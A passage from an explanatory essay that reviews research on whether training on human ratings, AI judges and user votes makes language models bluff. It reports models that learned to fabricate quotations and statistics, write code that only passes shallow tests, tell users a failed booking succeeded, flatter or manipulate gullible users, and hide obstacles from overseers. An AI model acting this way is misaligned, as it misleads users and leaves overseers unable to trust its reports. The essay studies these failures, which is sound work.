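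The assumptions leave out some of what experts do well. A lawyer might be suspicious of a case and check it first because the court it names doesn't hear that kind of dispute. An expert may also know which database to search. But experts can be overconfident and approve a claim because it fits what they learned years ago.

### How experts treat "I don't know"

Raters also have to approve honest admissions of ignorance, and expertise could make them more or less likely to do so. A specialist knows which questions have no settled answer and may distrust a model that sounds certain about them. But a specialist may also reject "I don't know" when the answer is in standard textbooks.

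In the earlier example, a fifth of the model's guesses are right. If an expert catches 90% of wrong guesses but approves "I don't know" only 10% of the time, because the questions seem easy, the expert approves 28% of guesses and so rewards bluffing more than honesty. Even an expert who caught every wrong guess would approve 20% of guesses, which is still more than the 10% for "I don't know". A lay rater who catches only 50% of wrong guesses but approves "I don't know" 70% of the time would approve 60% of guesses and so reward honesty more.

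The comparisons between experts and other raters provide almost no evidence on whether experts reward honest answers more. Wu and Aji planted errors in answers but included no answers that admitted ignorance. Krichevsky and colleagues counted acknowledging uncertainty as part of information quality, along with completeness, usefulness and several other criteria, but did not report a separate score for it. Hartmann let participants mark their own answers as uncertain, which does not show whether they would reward a model for doing so.

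No published study seems to have trained one model on experts' labels and another on lay raters' labels, then compared how often each model presents guesses as fact. In such an experiment, both groups would need to judge the same pairs of answers, including some with an honest "I don't know", under the same time limit and with access to the same sources. Comparing the labels that developers already buy would not be enough, because a lawyer paid $400 an hour and a rater paid $15 usually differ in their tasks, instructions and deadlines as well as in their knowledge.

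## Has training on human ratings been shown to make models mislead?

Researchers have compared models before and after training on a single kind of rating. The best-known comparison, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

### Stories and programs

In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between a right answer and a wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Several people who read the stories without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and the coding problems had an average of 34 automatic tests each. The researchers could therefore tell whether a model had improved or only looked better.

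They used two small open models, Llama 2 for the stories and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, and trained them with rewards from three sources:

- **Judgments of earlier answers.** People had judged answers and arguments about the same kind of story question, and the researchers trained a reward model on their verdicts.
- **Chatbot Arena votes.** A second reward model for the story questions learned from the public's votes on chatbots' replies.
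- **A simulated rater.** In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

The simulated rater imitated real raters fairly well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two real raters. Real raters' verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with whether a program worked.

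Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge answers from each model before and after training. For the stories, they recruited 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a practice round, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever argument the model produced. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, after removing people who cheated or wrote careless tests. Raters had three minutes per story question, with the story available, and ten minutes per program, with a tool for running their own tests.

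The pay was good and depended on accuracy. A correct verdict on a story question earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. Raters used the full three minutes, so they earned $30 to $60 an hour, not counting breaks. For programs, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was not, while "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea would average $5 by claiming certainty, so the scheme rewarded raters for overstating their confidence. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities.

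After training, raters approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories, judgments of earlier answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
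| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward, raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setup. The story questions had only two possible answers, so the model must have picked the same wrong one both times. Raters were therefore responding to a more persuasive argument rather than a more tempting answer.

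The detection rate for programs fell from about 70% to 52%. The new rate is below the 62.5% threshold from the earlier example, although that threshold does not strictly apply to models that cannot answer "I don't know". A detection rate therefore depends on the model as well as the raters, and can drop while pay and time limits stay the same.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Raters did not know which version of a model they were judging, and they spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds versus 540). Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

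Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward. Correctness improved, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the story questions, these models' arguments were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. These results suggest that the flawed rewards caused the misleading behaviour, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But an answer key is always right, so the comparison doesn't show how much it would have helped to pay raters better or give them more time.

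### How wrong answers became more convincing

One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Before training, the model supported the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. After training, it supported the same answer with apparent quotations from the text that named researchers and gave figures in billions of dollars. According to Wen and colleagues, the model fabricated this statistical evidence. A rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

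This is the same kind of bluff as the invented study on naps. The models made up evidence before training too, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and they might start an argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. After training, their arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to see.

Training changed the programs in a similar way. Incorrect programs written before training typically failed the first test a rater tried, while those written after training could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, only the later program fooled the rater, even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. The later programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. These programs contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past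 the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also looked for internal signs of deception with a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained with the flawed reward, the new probe did little better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a result as the probe failing on a new task, not as evidence that the model lacks an internal signal of fabrication.

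### The time limits came after training

The three-minute and ten-minute limits in this experiment applied only to the people who evaluated the finished models, and their judgments were not used in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hurried raters taught the models to mislead.

The training rewards came from other sources. The people who judged the earlier answers about stories were told to do their best and had no time limit. Chatbot Arena's voters are volunteers who may spend only a minute on a comparison, but they do so by choice. The simulated rater was a program that copied the habits of people in the pilot study.

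The experiment didn't compare levels of pay, time or expertise either. Everyone who judged the same task had the same pay scheme and time limit, and Wen and colleagues list the lack of raters with different abilities as a limitation.

More time would probably have helped raters with the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes about 15 minutes, so a rater with three minutes could read only a fifth of it. A longer limit might have reduced approval of wrong answers both before and after training, but we don't know whether it would have reduced the difference between the two approval rates.

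### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. The reward models for the story questions received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

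The model in training was also given only a small part of the story. The code cut the text off after at most 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that they didn't in 86–88% of cases. A model in this position can usually only guess and make the guess sound good. When the critics repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

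They then corrected these faults for the setup with Chatbot Arena votes:

1. They gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training.
2. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.
3. They had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The new instructions explain that an automatic check marks which quotations really appear in the story.

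Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it went from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

Some of this gain may have come from learning to finish an answer in the required format. The critics' training curves start at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that the model sometimes gave no usable answer at first. But format alone cannot explain accuracy above 70%.

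The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not ask people to judge the answers, so the new model's remaining mistakes could still have become more convincing. If raters approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it, as in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall from about 24% to 20%, because the model would make fewer mistakes. Users would accept fewer wrong answers overall, but would be less likely to notice any given one.

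The criticism affects the programming result less. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they did not retrain this model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The original researchers defended their experiment. They said they had intended the reward models to be flawed, to simulate flawed supervision, and had never told the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception. They said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer.

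Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presents its setup as standard RLHF without mentioning these choices. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs for the model in training, which did see part of it, so readers could not tell from the list that the two models' inputs differed. The critics accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' votes. But they argue that this experiment shows little about how often ordinary training on paid raters' labels has that effect.

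### Is a missing story like a missing half hour?

If the original researchers are right about the story, their experiment is somewhat relevant to working conditions after all. A GlobalLogic rater with 15 minutes for a long answer may never open the sources it cites. A rater who doesn't open them judges the answer by how it reads, as a reward model does without the story. The theory of raters who see only part of the work predicts that training on such ratings will reward answers for looking good.

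But even a hurried rater can usually check something. In three minutes, a rater can read the opening of a story or search it for a quotation, and one search may be enough to show that the quotation was invented. The reward model could never check the story this way.

The original researchers point out that judges in an earlier paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), didn't see the whole story either. That paper also supplied the untimed judgments for the first reward. Chandna and colleagues note that its judges had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were real and, in some conditions, a debate between two models.

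In that earlier work, making a single model more persuasive when it argued for one answer made AI judges less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers gained more than arguments for right ones. The judges became more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers and both were made more persuasive. A rater who reads one confident answer with no source or opposing argument is in the same position as the judges who heard from only one model.

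Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions. In this version, they again withheld the story from the reward model, and they shortened it for the model in training. The table compares what each model received.

| Model in training sees | Reward model sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the story | No story | Llama 2: accuracy about 52% before training, 50% after |
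| Start of the story | No story | Llama 3.1: accuracy stays near chance |
| Whole story | Whole story | Llama 3.1: accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |
| Whole story | No story | Not tested |

In the second version, the critics no longer found reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls. They conclude that the original result is fragile because it disappeared with a newer model and more realistic instructions, even though the story was still missing.

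That conclusion is fair for the fall in accuracy, but the original paper's main finding was that people approved more answers while accuracy barely changed. A model that stays near chance as its reward rises could be producing the same effect. The critics did not use human raters, so they could not show whether the model's wrong answers had become more convincing.

The untested combination in the last row most resembles the situation of a rater without enough time. In ordinary rating work, the model often has enough information to answer correctly, but the rater lacks the time to confirm the answer. A model in this position could learn to be accurate, even from a judge that never sees the story, if true arguments are usually easier to make convincing, but it could learn to bluff if false arguments can be made just as convincing.

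### A shop assistant that learned to say yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect, but the ratings behind it came from a language model. Its models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where they acted as assistants in an online shop. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and chose the service it preferred, producing 11,000 preference labels. Both papers call this RLHF, but it is AI feedback, so no rater's pay or time limit could have influenced the result.

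*Machine Bullshit* tested the assistants by giving them product details that the customer could not see. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as a certain type of screen. The cheapest product had the feature in some cases and lacked it in others, and in the rest the product data did not specify. The table shows what an assistant based on Llama 3 claimed in each case.

| What the product data showed | Claimed the feature was present, before → after training | Admitted it was unknown, before → after training |
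|---|---:|---:|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

Before training, the assistant usually admitted when it did not know whether a product had a feature. Afterwards it admitted this less than a tenth of the time, and usually told the customer that the product had the feature. An assistant based on Llama 2 changed in almost the same way.

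To separate bluffs from honest mistakes, Liang and colleagues compared what the assistant claimed with what it seemed to believe. They estimated its belief by asking it the same thing as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gave to each option. Their "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

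Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief that a statement is true when the model claims it is true, $\mu_0$ is the average when the model claims it is false, $\sigma_p$ is the spread of beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements the model claims are true.

Suppose a model answers yes half the time, and its average belief is 0.7 when it answers yes and 0.3 when it answers no, with a spread of 0.25. Then $r$ is 0.8 and the index is 0.2, because its answers mostly follow its beliefs. If it starts answering yes 80% of the time and the gap between the two averages shrinks to 0.1, the index rises to 0.84. A sincere model and one that always contradicts its beliefs would both score close to 0, so Liang and colleagues check the sign of $r$ to tell them apart.

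Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had become less committed to reporting what it knew, more than it had become confused about the products. The increase is more direct evidence of bluffing than a count of false answers, but it assumes that the multiple-choice probabilities reflect a model's beliefs, and training might have changed those probabilities too.

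The effect was much weaker outside the shopping conversations. Liang and colleagues had an AI grader look for empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. After training, each became 27 to 58 percentage points more common in the shopping conversations, but only about 8 to 10 points more common in a test covering 100 other kinds of assistant. These labels are uncertain because people asked to identify the same faults rarely agreed with one another, although the AI grader matched the majority view 70–90% of the time.

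### What the simulated customer knew

*RLHS* also changed what the simulated customer knew before giving a rating. In one version, the customer rated the service straight after the conversation. In the other, it first learned whether the product it had chosen met its requirement. The researchers trained a separate assistant on each set of ratings and tested both assistants on 200 people recruited through Prolific.

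| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored -1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People advised by the first assistant averaged below 0, so they did worse than if they had bought nothing. Yet until they learned what they had bought, they were as satisfied as people advised by the second assistant. If the developer had collected ratings only at the end of the conversation, the two assistants would have looked equally good.

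Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the rating conditions and measuring the trained model's honesty. Giving the rater better information before the rating produced a more honest assistant. However, the rater was a language model and didn't have to find the information itself. A paid human rater would have to find out whether an answer was true, and the experiment doesn't show how much time or money that would take.

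The effect on other tasks was again smaller. On a general hallucination test, where higher scores are better, the original Llama 3 model averaged 0.44. The assistant trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the one trained on ratings given after the outcome scored 0.50.

### Related experiments from 2026

No study published in 2026 seems to have corrected the faults in Wen and colleagues' test and repeated it on people. Researchers have recently studied related problems instead, mostly with automatic judges.

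*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for how far they changed a listener's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially. The study found that some of the fabrication came from deception and some from hallucination. It also found that explicit guidance and a reward that penalised misaligned tactics could improve both honesty and persuasiveness. This setup resembles rating work only when raters cannot tell a persuasive answer from a correct one, because they are not supposed to reward persuasion for its own sake.

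*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared AI judges of different strengths, which is roughly like comparing human raters with different levels of expertise. It trained small models on mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge accepted their answers. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted 47–54% of the wrong answers, and the weaker ones accepted 76–99%. In one case, the strongest judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

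The models did not become detectably more accurate with any of the judges, even the strongest. When the researchers used the correct answers as the reward instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 percentage points, so it could have learned more from a better signal. The smaller model showed no clear improvement even then, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

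## How much bluffing has causes other than the raters?

Language models give confident wrong answers before any rater has judged their work, and paid ratings are only one influence on whether they keep doing so. Developers also compare models on standard tests, collect votes from users, and use AI judges and automatic checks as rewards. Some of these causes of bluffing would not change if a vendor doubled its raters' time and pay.

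### Errors that start with the training text

Kalai and colleagues show that learning to continue text produces falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors. A language model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write falsehoods, at a rate of roughly

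$$\text{error rate when writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting}$$

Some facts are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but other people's birthdays do not help it work out a birthday it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not allow for answers such as "I don't know".

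Other errors come from a model's weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one.

No rater takes part in this first stage, so better working conditions could not prevent these errors, though they could affect whether the model later learns to admit that it doesn't know. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and Kalai and colleagues accept that later training, including RLHF, has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They try to explain why confident guesses remain after that training.

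### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Their explanation is that most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take such a test with 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. The honest model answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other model guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70, but it also gives 30 confident wrong answers. A developer who chooses by score will therefore keep the model that bluffs.

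A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Even a randomly guessed birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Letting a model search the web reduces the number of questions it has to guess, but guessing still scores higher when the search finds nothing.

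This incentive can exist without human raters, because a computer can compare the answers with a key. In the earlier formula for when guessing is the better strategy, such a test is like a rater who catches every wrong answer ($d = 1$) but never approves "I don't know" ($h = 0$). More time or money could not help this rater catch more errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and each mistake would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for a guess is then

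$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table applies this to the two models above.

| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer | Honest model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | -20 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

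Kalai and colleagues want to change the main tests instead of adding more tests of honesty, because a model that gained points for honesty on one test would still lose them on the others. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented details.

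The argument identifies an incentive to guess but does not measure how much bluffing it causes. Test scores affect a model only if developers train it for similar tests or use the scores to choose between versions. In those cases, better conditions for raters would not change the incentive.

### Votes from ordinary users

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these votes as an additional reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

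OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer $a$ points above a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering answer $b$ points higher. If votes make up a fraction $w$ of the total reward, the honest answer's lead is

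$$(1-w)\,a - w\,b$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the honest and flattering answers score equally when votes make up one third of the reward. The honest answer scores 0.2 points higher when votes make up 20%, and the flattering one scores 0.1 points higher when they make up 40%.

Better conditions for raters would not change how users vote, but they could help indirectly. If the main signal comes partly from raters, and more careful ratings raise $a$ to 1, flattery earns more reward only when votes make up more than half of the total. In its account, OpenAI does not say what the main signal was or whether raters contributed to it.

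Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, thought this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against these results. It released the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

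OpenAI's explanation is plausible but uncertain. The company calls it an early assessment and does not report retraining the model with each change removed, so it is unknown how much the votes contributed to the problem. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The GPT-4o update mainly made the model more flattering. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval can also produce bluffing. They started with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated users' approval and disapproval.

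In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to avoid this in three ways:

- It told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It carried on as if it had not tried to book yet, for example by asking for more details.
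- It tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Williams and colleagues made only some of the users gullible and willing to reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who tested the model on typical users could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original model.

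The researchers first tried mixing safety examples into the training, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also tried using AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This worked better, but sometimes the model learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

The experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real people would give it. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The booking example depends less on unusual users, since anyone who can't see the error might believe the assistant.

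Unpaid users differ from paid raters in ways that limit what better working conditions can achieve. A paid rater usually compares two answers under written instructions, and the vendor can check the work with gold questions. A user rates one answer to their own question, and nobody checks the rating. Users may also like to hear that they are right, and they often rate an answer before they learn the outcome. Someone with a false booking confirmation might give it a thumbs-up and discover the problem at the airport. A developer could show a paid rater the error message from the booking attempt and allow time to read it.

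### AI judges that like flattery

Developers can also replace raters with AI judges, which have biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that might influence a judge: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions were rewrites by the same model. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice.

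People preferred the sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, so on average they had no preference. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75–85% of the time. In the paper's example, the plain answer mentions the benefits of exercise, while the sycophantic one tells the user "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praises the question.

If a developer openly replaces raters with judges like these, better conditions for the remaining raters cannot remove the judges' bias. But conditions could matter when raters secretly use chatbots, as some do despite bans, because raters with enough time have less need for them. Suppose a third of the labels come from chatbots that pick the flattering answer 80% of the time, and the rest come from people who pick it half the time. The flattering answer wins 60% of comparisons overall. Strong optimisation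 ($\beta = 3$) would then raise a model's rate of flattery from 50% to 77%. A developer who believes that all the labels came from people might conclude that people like flattery.

These results are about flattery, and the flattering answers did not have to contain false statements, so the results do not show whether AI judges catch more or fewer errors than people do. A judge that gives flattery high scores might still flag an invented drug interaction that a hurried rater would miss. Replacing the rater with that judge could then make a model more sycophantic but less prone to bluffing. The three judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

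Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data. The models favored flattery about as much as people did, but they overrated jargon and vague answers, disagreeing with the human majority more than half the time on both. Vagueness matters for honesty because a vague claim is hard to prove wrong. A model could learn to hide its ignorance by saying that exercise "supports health" instead of naming a specific benefit.

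Some of this bias may develop after the raters finish. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the labels favoured it only 54.4% of the time. On the researchers' own test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of -0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models apparently relied on these features much more than people did. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse reduced the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without any change to the raters' work.

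### Checks that ignore the explanation

Programming work can be rewarded without a judge. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, gives a model a software problem and counts its solution as correct if the changed program passes a set of automatic tests. A model that admits it could not solve the problem gets no credit.

Suppose an online shop miscalculates discounts, and the automatic tests try two discount codes. A model could pass by writing a program that returns the right price for every code, or one that does so only for those two. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for passing two easy tests did more harm than rewarding it based on the full answer key, so the damage depends on how much the tests leave out.

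Models that write code usually also tell the user what they did, but even a perfect set of tests checks only the code. A model that could not test the payment page earns the same reward whether it says so or writes "fixed and fully tested", so the tests encourage neither the honest summary nor the false one.

Better conditions for people who compare answers would not change this reward. Conditions might matter more for people who write the criteria, as Katya and her colleagues did for Mercor. Someone with too little time could write a rubric that leaves out important errors, and an automatic grader would then miss those errors every time it used the rubric.

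### New models still leave out bad news

Recent models still hide problems from users. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, and that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and reported its actions.

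OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score may be less aligned than its predecessor.

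The cause can't be determined from the omissions alone. An automatic check might ignore the fact that a model left out an obstacle, a user might be happier not hearing about it, and a hurried rater might never notice it. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the behaviour depends partly on what a model is told when it is used. This finding doesn't show how the model acquired the behaviour.

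### What developers disclose about the mix

An outsider would need to know how much of a model's training depends on raters before estimating their share of the problem. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, the company first trains its models on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", then uses rewards "from a variety of sources". They reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. OpenAI says that the weight of each reward shapes the model's behaviour, but it does not give the weights or say which rewards depend on paid raters.

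System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's safety, mostly describe how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about one of its more than 70 pages to the model's data and training. Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI preference labels behind the newest models is not public. Without that information, any percentage for the raters' share of bluffing would be a guess.

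Even a complete list of sources and weights would not be enough to work out how much bluffing each source causes, because their effects do not simply add up. Suppose a model bluffs 10% of the time before training, raters' labels add 0.85 points to the score of a bluff, and a separate automatic reward adds another 0.85. The table shows the result after moderate optimisation ($\beta = 1$).

| Rewards used in training | How often the model bluffs |
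|---|---:|
| Neither | 10.0% |
| Raters' labels only | 20.6% |
| Automatic reward only | 20.6% |
| Both | 37.8% |

Together, the two rewards increase bluffing by 27.8 percentage points. Adding the raters' bias to a model with no other bias increases it by 10.6 points, or 38% of the combined increase. But removing the raters' bias from the model trained on both rewards would reduce bluffing by 17.2 points, or 62% of the combined increase. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a developer deciding whether to improve raters' conditions, because it measures how much bluffing would fall without the raters' bias. To measure this reduction for a real model, the developer would have to train the model twice, changing only the raters' labels.

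## Which changes to rating work would make models more honest?

A developer can check how consistent a rating is by asking the same person for it twice. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people born in 75 countries, includes some replies that the same person scored more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which two scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's standard answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, and a reward model trained on these ratings would learn from all three.

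### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference:

- **Time:** does the rater give the same item a similar score later?
- **Wording:** does the rater give similar scores to two prompts that mean the same thing?
- **Order:** does the rater make the same choice when the answers swap places?
- **Related items:** do the rater's judgments on different items about the same value fit together?

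The wording test used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. Raters' scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

The paper also reports that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, but also for 11 when they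 came only from the less consistent half.

This filter measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. Because it did not use repeated questions, someone who sensibly rated a mild privacy request low and a serious one high could look inconsistent. The ratings also concern harm rather than truth, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

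A rater can pass all four tests and still be wrong. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will apply that meaning every time, and someone who likes confident answers will keep choosing them. Filtering by consistency could therefore make a model bluff more. Suppose 40% of raters always choose a bluff over "I don't know", 30% click at random, and 30% check carefully and choose the bluff in 30% of comparisons. Raters then choose the bluff in 64% of comparisons overall. If a consistency test removes only the random clickers, that rises to 70%.

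Consistency tests are cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They estimate that including reworded questions brings the extra cost to 15–25%, and that a full study with later retests and interviews adds at least 50%. A developer also needs gold questions with convincing errors to find raters who are consistently wrong.

### Letting raters say they cannot judge

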